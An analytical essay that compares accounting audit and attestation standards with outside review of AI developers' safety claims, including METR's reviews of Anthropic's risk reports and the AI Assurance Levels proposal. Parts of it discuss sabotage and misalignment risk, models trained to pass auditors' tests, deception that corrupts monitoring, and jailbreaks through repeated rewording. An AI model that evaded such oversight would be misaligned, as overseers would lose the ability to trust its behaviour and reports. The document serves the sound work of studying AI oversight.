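The practitioner then needs criteria. For the cement company these might be a published method for counting emissions, including rules about which factories to include and how to convert tonnes of fuel into tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suitable criteria have five qualities:

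- relevance: they produce information that helps users make decisions
- completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions
- reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results
- neutrality: they don't bias the answer
- understandability: users can follow the result

Users must also be able to see the criteria. Vague expectations and one person's judgements of their own experience don't qualify as criteria. A company can't avoid a demanding standard by claiming "substantial compliance" with it, because readers wouldn't know which requirements it had missed.

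Practitioners can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from the law, or if a recognised expert body issued them through an open process and they meet users' needs. A company may also write criteria for a specific engagement, but the practitioner has to make sure that they don't produce a misleading result. A safety framework that an AI developer wrote for itself would need the same check.

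When only part of a subject has suitable criteria, the practitioner can attest to that part, but may need to make clear that the report doesn't cover the rest. The IAASB also tells practitioners to consider whether a company has offered its most flattering part for examination. Its example is an organisation that wants a report on a few successful environmental programmes but doesn't mention larger ones that did worse.

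The practitioner has to settle most of this before accepting the work. If the client's proposed terms restrict the work so much that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must not accept it as an assurance engagement unless the law requires them to.

### Gathering the evidence

The practitioner first works out where the claim is most likely to be wrong. At the cement company, that might be a recently acquired factory with poor fuel records. They then design checks for those areas. If they plan to rely on the company's own controls, such as a monthly comparison of fuel meters with invoices, they have to test whether those controls work.

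In auditing, evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, a document is more reliable than a later recollection, and watching a control operate is more reliable than asking about it. The IAASB allows for exceptions, such as when an outside source knows little about the subject. It expects evidence to be persuasive but rarely conclusive.

The practitioner must also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all relevant information it knows about. A refusal counts as evidence and may affect the practitioner's conclusion.

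Accountants can bring in a specialist, such as a chemist who understands kilns, for subjects outside their expertise, but they must first check the specialist's competence and objectivity. The accountants remain solely responsible for the conclusion, and if the report names the specialist, it must not suggest otherwise. They must also keep records that would let an experienced practitioner with no connection to the job understand what they did, what they found, and how they reached their main judgements.

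### Reasonable assurance, limited assurance and agreed-upon procedures

The conclusion a practitioner can give depends on how much of this work they do. For reasonable assurance, they do enough to make the chance of missing a material error acceptably low. They then give a positive conclusion, such as "In our opinion, the company's emissions figure of 2 million tonnes is fairly stated in all material respects."

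For limited assurance, the practitioner examines fewer items and relies more on interviews and checks of whether trends look plausible. The conclusion is weaker: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the emissions figure is materially wrong." That statement could be true even if the practitioner had barely looked, so the report must describe the work in more detail than a reasonable-assurance report would. It must also warn that the assurance is substantially lower.

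Even in a limited-assurance engagement, the practitioner must plan enough work to meaningfully increase users' confidence. If they find a sign of a material error, they must keep investigating until they can decide whether there is one. They also can't switch from a reasonable-assurance engagement to a limited one because they failed to get the evidence they needed.

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner performs a fixed list of checks and reports the results without an overall conclusion. For example, a practitioner might write, "We compared 40 fuel invoices with the company's records. The amounts matched in 38 cases, and in the other two the invoice showed more fuel." Readers must decide what the two mismatches mean. Under the PCAOB's *AT Section 201*, the parties who will use the report take responsibility for whether the checks were sufficient for their purposes.

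American accountants call reasonable-assurance work an "examination" and limited-assurance work a "review". They also count agreed-upon procedures as attestation, as CAMICO explains, whereas the IAASB doesn't count them as assurance. So a reader who knows only that an accountant in the United States "attested" to something needs to ask which kind of engagement it was.

A practitioner can also split a complicated claim and give each part a different level of assurance. For example, the cement company might get reasonable assurance on its fuel use and limited assurance, which is weaker, on its estimate of its suppliers' emissions.

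The American standards are layered, with general rules for all attestations, rules for each type of engagement, and extra requirements for some subjects. In February 2026 the AICPA proposed revisions that would add a layer for sustainability information, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes*. Accounting Today's *AICPA proposes changes to sustainability attestation standards* reports that the new rules would take effect in June 2029.

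### How errors and missing evidence change an opinion

Auditors look for material errors, meaning those large or important enough to affect a reader's decisions. They don't promise that every figure is right. When they find a material error, they judge whether its effects are pervasive. Under the IAASB's definition, effects are pervasive if they extend beyond specific parts of the information or are confined to parts that make up a substantial proportion of the whole. An error in a disclosure is also pervasive if the disclosure is fundamental to readers' understanding.

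If a company reports a pre-tax profit of $10 million, its auditor might set a materiality threshold of $500,000, following the common rule of thumb of 5% of profit. The auditor might then find any of the following problems, and the company might refuse to fix it.

| What the auditor finds | Effect on the accounts | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| The company left out a $200,000 bill | Below the threshold | Unmodified |
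| Stock that nobody will buy is still in the accounts at $1.5 million | Material, but mostly limited to stock and profit | Qualified: the accounts are fair "except for" the stock |
| The company recorded sales too early throughout the business, and the $10 million profit should be a $4 million loss | Material and pervasive | Adverse: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor can't get records for a foreign affiliate that supplied $1.5 million of the profit | Possibly material, but limited to the affiliate | Qualified for the possible effects |
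| The company won't let the auditor check most of its sales and stock | Possibly material and pervasive | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

Errors that are each below the threshold can exceed it together, as three missing bills of $200,000 each would. Auditors therefore keep a running list of all uncorrected errors except trivial ones.

Materiality doesn't depend only on size. A $200,000 payment could be material if it was a bribe, or if correcting it would put the company in breach of a loan agreement. American auditors use the Supreme Court's legal test, as PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* notes. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information.

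Adverse opinions and disclaimers are easy to confuse because neither is a clean opinion. An auditor issues an adverse opinion when there is enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are wrong, and a disclaimer when there isn't enough evidence to tell. PCAOB's *AS 3105* forbids an auditor who has found material errors to use a disclaimer as a softer alternative.

The board also requires a qualified opinion to contain "except" or "exception", because it considers "subject to" not forceful enough. An auditor who disclaims an opinion shouldn't list the tests they completed, since a long list could make the report look more reassuring than it is. For the same reason, they can't add favourable opinions on individual items. If the client has imposed restrictions that significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion.

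Auditors also have to describe any limits on their work in their own report. The client can't explain those limits in a note to its accounts, because describing the scope of the audit is the auditor's responsibility.

Investors rarely see these worse opinions on companies listed in the United States. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), generally won't accept accounts whose auditor has given an adverse opinion, a disclaimer, or a qualified opinion over an accounting error or missing evidence. Companies therefore have a strong reason to correct the accounts or produce the missing records before the auditor signs. Much of an audit's effect may come from these corrections, which readers of the final opinion never learn about.

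The rules for limited-assurance work are less settled. The IAASB lets practitioners qualify or disclaim a limited-assurance conclusion when they can't get enough evidence. American standards for reviews have been more restrictive, but in 2025 the AICPA's standards board proposed allowing the same, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board exposure drafts*.

### The signed report

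An audit report on a listed American company begins with the opinion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, the auditor addresses the report to the shareholders and the board of directors, names the accounts and the period they cover, and gives its conclusion. In the next section, on the basis for the opinion, the auditor states that the accounts are management's responsibility, that the auditor must be independent of the company, and that the audit was designed to give reasonable assurance. The auditor signs and dates the report and states the year it became the company's auditor.

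Clean opinions use such standard wording that they look much alike. To make the reports more informative, the PCAOB requires most auditors of listed companies to describe any "critical audit matters". These are matters that the auditor raised with the company's audit committee, that concern material items, and that required especially difficult judgement. An example might be valuing a patent whose worth depends on sales ten years from now. The auditor has to explain why each matter was difficult and how the audit dealt with it. The PCAOB expects most audits to have at least one.

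This section doesn't soften the opinion or add a separate verdict on the patent. The auditor isn't expected to reveal information that the company has kept private unless the explanation needs it, but the company doesn't decide whether an explanation appears.

An auditor has no duty to keep testing after the date of the report, but they have to respond if they later learn of a fact that might have changed it. A conclusion about a process, such as how a company controls access to its computers, normally covers only the period the auditor examined and doesn't guarantee that the process will keep working.

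### What is inside a SOC 2 report

System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 reports apply this method to computer security, which is closer to AI than company accounts are. For example, a payroll company may hold the bank details of its clients' employees. The clients can't all inspect its servers, so the company hires an accounting firm to examine its security and shares the firm's report with them.

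The report has separate sections written by the company and the auditor. Management writes a description of the system, often dozens of pages long. It covers the software, staff, data and main controls, and any work the company leaves to suppliers such as a cloud host. It also lists precautions that clients have to take themselves. In a separate assertion, management states that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the criteria.

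The criteria come from the AICPA and fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company decides whether to include the other four and which of its systems to cover. The criteria are broad. One requires a company to restrict access to its systems, for instance, but the company designs the controls. Two companies with clean reports may therefore have quite different protections.

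The auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and whether the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 1 report, the opinion covers only those two questions and applies to a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also concludes whether the controls worked throughout a period, commonly six months to a year.

A Type 2 report also contains a long table of the auditor's tests. One of the payroll company's controls might be to close the accounts of departing staff within one working day. The auditor picks 25 people who left during the period and compares their leaving dates with the system's records. If the company closed 23 accounts on time but left two open for nine days, the auditor reports those two as an "exception".

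An exception doesn't always lead to a qualified opinion. If the auditor finds that nobody had used the two accounts and that another control would have blocked access to them from outside the office, the company may still have met the criterion. If the company had left half the accounts open, the auditor would probably qualify the opinion. A client who worries about former employees can read the table and reach a stricter conclusion than the auditor did.

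Management often responds to exceptions in a final section. The auditor labels that section as outside the opinion, so readers can tell the company's response from the auditor's findings.

The auditor restricts the full report to people who know enough to interpret it, such as clients, prospective clients and regulators. Companies usually ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. The SOC 3 report, a shorter version for everyone else, includes the opinion but leaves out the detailed tests. The public can therefore learn that the payroll company passed, but not that two accounts stayed open.

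Some companies call themselves "SOC 2 certified", although a SOC 2 report gives an opinion, which may be qualified, rather than a certificate. To address a similar problem, the IAASB requires practitioners who express a conclusion through a symbol, such as a seal on a website, to make the written report readily available with it.

### The auditor's duty to read the rest of the document

An auditor's opinion on the accounts usually appears in an annual report that also contains a letter from the chair, sales figures and descriptions of new products. Readers may assume that the auditor checked the whole report.

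The audit doesn't cover the rest of the document in which the accounts appear, but the auditor has to read it. Under PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment* (2017), the auditor must consider whether anything in it materially conflicts with the accounts. Suppose the accounts show a profit of $10 million and the chair's letter gives it as $14 million. The auditor first works out whether the accounts, the audit report or the letter needs to change. If the letter is wrong, the auditor asks the company to correct it. If the company refuses, the auditor tells the audit committee and considers describing the conflict in the audit report, refusing to let the company use the audit report in the document, or resigning.

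The duty doesn't include confirming the other information. If the chair writes that customers love the new product, the auditor doesn't have to ask any customers. Under PCAOB's *AI 20*, the same is true of management's statements about its own financial controls when nobody has hired the auditor to examine them.

The IAASB has a similar rule for attestations outside financial accounts. The rule also covers material factual errors unrelated to the attested claim, if the practitioner notices them. For annual reports, the IAASB's revised auditing standard requires an "intelligent read", according to FM magazine's *Revised IAASB standard increases auditors’ involvement with “other information”* (2015).

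If METR's passage in the system card for Mythos 5.1 had been an audit opinion, METR would have had to compare it with Anthropic's summary at the front of the card. METR might still not have objected to the summary, because contradictions are easier to catch this way than true sentences that leave out a caveat.

### Common Criteria certificates

Security evaluators also check claims in this way under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. Governments and other large buyers often ask for it.

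The vendor writes a "security target", which identifies the product and version, the threats the product should resist, the conditions it needs to resist them, and its security features. A licensed laboratory, usually hired by the vendor, then examines the design documents and tests the product. The laboratory sends a detailed technical report to a certification body, which in Germany, for example, is a government agency. The certification body checks the laboratory's work, issues the certificate, and publishes its own report with the security target.

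The laboratory's technical report normally stays confidential, and the vendor can remove trade secrets from the public version of the security target. Outsiders therefore see the claim and the official conclusion, but not most of the evidence.

Many certificates give an Evaluation Assurance Level from 1 to 7. The level indicates how thorough the evaluation was, much as reasonable and limited assurance do. It doesn't rank products by security, because a product can be evaluated at level 4 against modest security claims.

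Microsoft's Windows 2000, a well-known example, earned a level 4 certificate in 2002 for meeting requirements that assumed well-managed users who weren't hostile. The certificate was accurate on those terms but meant little for a computer on the open internet, which buyers could learn only by reading the assumptions.

To limit this problem, governments and groups of buyers and vendors write "protection profiles", shared requirements for a type of product. A vendor that follows one has less freedom to choose an easy claim, and buyers can compare products more fairly. The profile itself still has to be good. The Windows 2000 requirements came from one written by the US National Security Agency.

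A certificate applies to a particular version and configuration. A vendor that changes the product has to ask the certification body to extend the certificate to the new version. For a minor change, the vendor may only need to show that security is unaffected, but a major change requires further evaluation.

### Oil reserves and expert consents

American securities law provides two more models, and both deal with what happens when a company uses an outsider's name.

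An oil company's value depends heavily on how much oil it can profitably extract, which nobody can measure directly. Many companies hire petroleum engineers to estimate their reserves or to audit an in-house estimate. In an audit, the engineers review the data and methods and give an opinion on whether the estimate is reasonable. They often accept a total within 10% of their own estimate.

SEC rules don't require a company to hire these engineers. But if the company states in a filing that a third party prepared or audited its estimates, Item 1202 of Regulation S-K requires it to attach a report by that third party. In the report, the engineers must state who asked for the work and why, what share of the company's reserves it covers, and which data, methods and economic assumptions they used. They must also discuss the uncertainties, summarise their conclusions and sign the report.

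The company can still describe the result in its own words in the main document. Investors can compare that description with the signed report in the same filing and see whether the engineers looked at 95% of the reserves or only 30%. The attached report needn't include everything the engineers gave the company, so private details can be left out.

When a company registers securities for sale to the public and quotes or summarises an expert's report as the expert's work, it generally has to file the expert's written consent. For example, an engineering firm that valued a mine at $300 million can refuse consent if the mining company's prospectus cites that figure but leaves out an important condition attached to it.

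Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue experts over material errors in the parts of a company's registration documents attributed to them with their consent. This gives the experts a financial reason to read those parts carefully. They can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe what they wrote. The Act doesn't require an expert's consent for an ordinary annual report by itself, but it can if the company incorporates the report into its registration documents.

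The consent rule lets the company write the summary but gives the expert a veto over it. OpenAI's arrangement with METR for the GPT-5.6 Sol report was the reverse.

| Field | Who writes the claim | Who writes the conclusion | Where they appear | Who may edit the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Management | The audit firm | Together in the annual report | Management edits the accounts, and only the auditor edits the opinion |
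| SOC 2 | The service company's management, in its description and assertion | The accounting firm | Together in one report with restricted circulation | Each edits its own sections |
| Common Criteria | The vendor, in the security target | The laboratory, in a confidential report, and the certification body, in a public one | The certification body publishes its report with the security target | The vendor edits the security target and may remove trade secrets from the public version, and the certification body decides its own conclusion |
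| Oil reserves, when the company cites a third party | The company | The petroleum engineers | The claim is in the company's filing, with the engineers' report attached | The company edits the filing, and the engineers sign their own report |
| Expert consents | The company, in the registration documents | The expert | The company quotes or summarises the expert's report and files the consent with it | The company edits the summary but needs the expert's consent to use it |

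## The case for a formal opinion on the developer's claims

AI developers' safety claims could go through a similar process, in which an independent party examines confidential evidence and signs a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, is the fullest plan for this. Lead author Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits of AI developers. Some of his 47 co-authors work for METR or Apollo Research, which might one day carry out such audits. Not all the authors endorse everything in the paper.

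The main argument for a formal opinion is that much of the evidence behind a safety claim has to stay secret. Details of a safeguard can help an attacker, and records of how a company trains its models are valuable to its rivals. An auditor could read this material under a confidentiality agreement and publish a conclusion that outsiders can use.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was pleased with how much Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, including some alarming facts, but only on the assumption that the company hadn't left out the worst without saying so. Readers can't check that assumption from the public version, but an auditor with the full version could.

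Someone outside the company would also have to say whether the claim is right, which is what most readers care about. Anthropic could describe METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 as "consistent with" its own low risk rating because METR hadn't given a verdict on the rating. An auditor would have to give an opinion on the rating or state plainly that it has no opinion.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help the market as well. Customers and insurers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each investigating a model themselves. At present, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one while spending less. This prediction depends on customers treating a good audit as a reason to buy.

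### What the auditors would examine

Under the proposal, auditors would verify a developer's claims. They would also judge its systems and practices against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice. This goes beyond attestation, because an auditor could report a danger even if the developer had made no claim about it.

The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. They would examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the company. A developer might have a well-guarded public chatbot and a more capable internal model with broad permissions and weak monitoring. Or its public product might be secure while the servers that store the model's weights are exposed. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model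 without the protections the auditors had tested.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts seems safe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window might still do harm once an engineer connects it to tools and lets it work for hours. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying tendencies safe to use. Auditors therefore need to know about the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

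To protect the company's secrets, auditors might work at its offices or on laptops it monitors. But the company shouldn't be able to watch the auditors' tests, since it might then train its models to pass them.

Each audit report would have the same parts: scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full version. The public would get a summary or a redacted copy, much as clients get a SOC 2 report and the public gets a SOC 3. The company could correct factual errors but shouldn't be able to influence the conclusions.

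Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should draw "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without a good reason, and they cite accounting standards as precedents. Under those standards, however, missing evidence alone never leads to an adverse opinion. The same rule would suit AI audits, because a refusal may be suspicious, but an auditor who called the company's claim false on that basis would be guessing.

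### The four AI Assurance Levels

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At each higher level, auditors get all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | Work and access | Example of what an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with several versions of the model, some internal information and interviews with key staff | In three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
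| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months, with internal safety documents, samples of logs, wider staff interviews and tests with all safeguards removed | We reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to every model, continuous monitoring and the authority to examine anything | We can see all major training runs, and computing records show no hidden run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, and tampered chips |
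| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several independent teams, with surprise inspections and cryptographic records from the hardware | Those records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion, and unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

None of the four example conclusions is that a model is safe. In the AAL-1 example, the auditor reports only finding nothing wrong, as an accountant does when giving limited assurance. The AAL-2 example is stronger but covers what the company did, which is easier to establish than how dangerous its model is.

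AAL-2 still falls short of a financial audit in one respect, because financial auditors have to look for material fraud as well as honest error. Brundage and colleagues expect audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 to catch mistakes and sloppiness, but mostly not intentional deception. A reader who worries that a developer might lie would need AAL-3 or higher.

According to the proposal, AAL-1 was achievable immediately as of January 2026, and AAL-2 was achievable by the middle of the year, given some investment. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing technology, though possible in 2027 if serious spending began soon. Its rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal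 for the leading developers.

A high level doesn't mean a good result, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. The examples are mostly favourable because companies are expected to fix many problems before the auditor publishes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The closest existing practice to a formal opinion began in October 2025 with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues set out the case for Anthropic's "very low" rating of sabotage risk, meaning the risk of harmful actions that its models take on their own. They described the exercise as a trial run for duties that the company's safety framework might later impose. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

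METR said in 2024 that it wasn't an auditor. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that nobody should regard METR as having audited GPT-4 or Claude, because its early work on those models was informal pilots and research. METR's priority was to develop the science of testing, which others could use in audits.

By November 2026 METR had published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, as METR's *Updates* shows. The first covered the 2025 pilot. The second, in March 2026, covered a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and the third, in May, covered the automated research part of the February risk report. METR reviewed two sections of the August risk report in October and November.

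METR assesses Anthropic's individual claims as well as its overall conclusion. It judges separately whether Anthropic presents enough evidence and presents it fairly (adequacy of information), whether the conclusion follows from that evidence (analytical rigour), and whether METR itself agrees with the conclusion. For the last judgement, METR may rely on things it knows from elsewhere. It also distinguishes significant problems from places where a little more analysis would help.

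Separating these judgements is useful because the claims in a risk report depend on one another. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic claimed that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It supported this with four claims, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. In two of them, it claimed only that such misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".

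Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but to much less if they share a blind spot. A reviewer could find each piece adequate, fault the reasoning that combines them, and still agree with the conclusion for other reasons, which a single verdict on the whole section would not show.

METR also examined Anthropic's redactions. It read an unredacted text for both the 2025 pilot and the report on Opus 4.6, so it could compare the full argument with the public version. Unlike an ordinary reader, a reviewer with both versions can check whether a deleted passage contained evidence that the conclusion depends on, and whether the remaining text is misleading without it. The reviewer can also check whether the company's stated reason for secrecy fits the passage, and whether the company deleted bad news more readily than good.

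The March review showed how a reviewer can influence a report before it is final. METR (2026) read two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, one dated 11 February and one that Anthropic sent it on 3 March. It published a separate review of each and described the differences between them. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if later changes affected its opinion. In its review of the March version, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had reservations about some of the supporting claims.

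Readers of company accounts rarely learn what an auditor made the company correct, but METR let its readers see the developer's work both before and after correction. This is less tidy, but readers learn more about the quality of the developer's work before anyone checks it.

### Which opinion would fit the May 2026 review

METR's May review found too little support for Anthropic's claim of very low risk from automated research. The claim covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and it rested partly on a survey of how people used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and the framing could have affected the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people answer this kind of survey inaccurately.

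Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And it had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up AI research before being able to fully automate it, which could be dangerous too.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had been limited to the evidence in the original report. But by May, METR's own tests had indicated that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, and METR's updated review reached the same two conclusions.

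An auditor's opinion would depend on which sentence Anthropic had asked the auditor to check. Suppose it was "The risk is very low." Auditors may gather their own evidence, so they could give a favourable opinion even if the company's argument was weak. METR's tests would count as evidence, but the lack of public reports is weak support for a positive conclusion about a risk of catastrophe. Limited assurance seems about right, with METR stating that it had found nothing to suggest that the claim was wrong.

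Suppose the sentence was "The evidence in this report shows that the risk is very low." The opinion would have to be adverse, because METR judged that the argument failed. METR had everything it needed to make that judgment, which rules out a disclaimer. A qualified opinion would suit a flaw that affected only part of the case, like the miscounted answer, but METR's criticisms applied to the whole argument.

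The choice of sentence matters because readers have different concerns. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. The agreement could reassure someone who wanted to know in May whether Opus 4.6 was about to automate science, but anyone deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next risk report had reason to worry about the argument. Criteria for AI risk reports should include the accountants' requirement of a reasonable basis, so that a developer can't get a clean opinion on a conclusion that was only a lucky guess.

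### The reviews of the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of the August report with very different access. For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

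This falls short of AAL-1, which includes testing the model. Reviewers who have only a document can find gaps in an argument, but they have to trust the company's account of what it did and found.

METR had much more information for the section on automated research because it was already in the middle of an 11-week assessment of Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff interviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much the company's research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

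An auditor would have treated the low rating and the understatement separately. The auditor could have reached a favourable conclusion on the rating. The understatement was a problem of presentation, and an auditor who thought it material would have asked Anthropic to correct the public report before signing the opinion. Anthropic could have left out confidential figures, but an auditor couldn't have given a clean opinion if leaving them out made the text materially misleading.

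It is harder to give an opinion on a claim about the threshold. Proof that the models had crossed it would be grounds for an adverse opinion on any claim that they hadn't, but METR didn't establish that they had. METR wasn't kept from the evidence either, but much of what it saw had "multiple plausible interpretations", as it wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The criteria are part of the problem, because two competent auditors could read the same data and disagree about whether progress had sped up dramatically. An accountant would probably have refused to attest to a claim about the threshold until Anthropic defined it more exactly.

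Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the day METR published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, which mainly concerns the 11-week assessment. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to measure by how much. He accepted that the company's heavy redactions made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that revealing what drove the speed-up would help competitors go faster and so increase the danger.

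He also promised that Anthropic would analyze where it stood against its own framework. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So Anthropic moved towards METR's view on the threshold without conceding that the August report had been wrong.

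### A worked example with refusals

A narrower claim shows what formal opinions might look like in AI. Suppose a developer states, "Our model refuses at least 95% of the requests in a published set of 20,000 harmful requests, both overall and in each of the set's five topics." The topics are weapons, hacking, fraud, drugs and harassment, with 4,000 requests each.

Before anyone runs a test, the criteria have to identify the exact version of the model and the filters around it, limit the model to one attempt at each request, and define a refusal as an answer that gives no help that would make the harm easier. An apology followed by instructions doesn't count as a refusal.

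A computer can easily run all 20,000 requests, but people have to judge the answers. The auditor picks 1,000 answers at random from each topic, 5,000 in total. At a minute per answer, reading them takes about 83 hours. Because this is a sample, the auditor also calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true refusal rate.

| What the auditor finds | What it means for the claim | Opinion |
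|---|---|---|
| In the weakest topic, the model refused 968 of 1,000 requests, so the true rate is probably between 95.5% and 97.7% | The claim holds in every topic | Unmodified |
| The model refused 98% in four topics but only 88% in fraud (probably 85.8% to 89.9%), and the company won't change its claim | The overall rate is 96%, so the error is confined to fraud | Qualified: the claim is fair "except for" fraud |
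| The model refused 98% in four topics, and the company won't show the auditor any answers about weapons | If the model refused only 80% of the weapons requests, the overall rate would be 94.4% | Qualified for the possible effects |
| The model refused 4,050 of 5,000 requests and missed 95% in every topic | The overall rate is 81%, so the claim is wrong throughout | Adverse |
| The company supplies 5,000 saved answers, 98% of them refusals, but won't let the auditor run the model or confirm which version wrote them | The auditor can't tell whether the claim is right | Disclaimer |

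In the adverse case, the developer's claim might be too high because its grading software counted every answer that began with "I'm sorry" as a refusal, including those that went on to help. An auditor who found this early would tell the company, which could lower its claim to 80% and ask for an opinion on that. Since the model refused 81% of the requests in the sample, the true overall rate could be slightly below 80%, and the auditor would need more evidence before accepting the new figure.

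The auditor has to judge how much the missing weapons answers matter. They make up a fifth of the set, and a reader might care about them more than all the rest. If the auditor thinks the weapons topic is fundamental to the claim, a disclaimer would be more suitable than a qualified opinion.

Some results don't justify any opinion yet. If the model refused 955 of the 1,000 sampled hacking requests, the true rate would probably lie between 94.0% and 96.6%, so it could be above or below the threshold. The auditor could then read the other 3,000 hacking answers. If the model had refused 3,820 of the 4,000 requests, the rate for that run would be 95.5%, with no sampling error. The model might still answer differently on another run, so the criteria should specify whether the claim covers one run or an average over many.

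For limited assurance, the auditor might review the developer's method and read only 100 answers. If 97 were refusals, the true refusal rate could be from about 91.5% to 99%. The auditor could report that it found no sign that the claim was wrong, but couldn't responsibly confirm it.

Even the unmodified opinion would cover less than many readers might think, because attackers don't stop after one attempt. If each rewording of a request had an independent 3% chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 rewordings would succeed about 46% of the time, even though the developer's claim and the auditor's opinion would both still be true.

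### Objections and replies

A fair objection to formal opinions is that AI has no agreed criteria for the claims that matter most. Auditors can assess the claim in the refusal example because every term in it is defined. "The risk of catastrophe is very low" has no definition that two auditors would apply in the same way, and the companies themselves write the safety frameworks that might supply one.

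Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set their own measures and criteria where a company's are poor. They also want an accreditation programme for auditors and a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards and discipline auditors who fall short. These institutions would take time to build, but meanwhile auditors could give opinions on narrow claims, such as whether a company ran every test its framework requires before releasing a model. Claims about overall risk are better suited to reasoned reviews like METR's, in which the reviewer can explain a disagreement at length.

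Other critics worry about false comfort. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), a response to Anthropic's plan to embed outside evaluators in the company, argues that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

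In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed the access but said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

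These are strong reasons not to call METR's present work an audit, but weaker reasons not to have audits, since the critics are measuring METR against standards that a proper audit would have to meet. The proposal includes limits on people moving between auditors and AI companies, disclosure of financial ties and, at AAL-3, payment by someone other than the developer. Social ties would need rules too, which may be difficult in a small field where many experts know one another.

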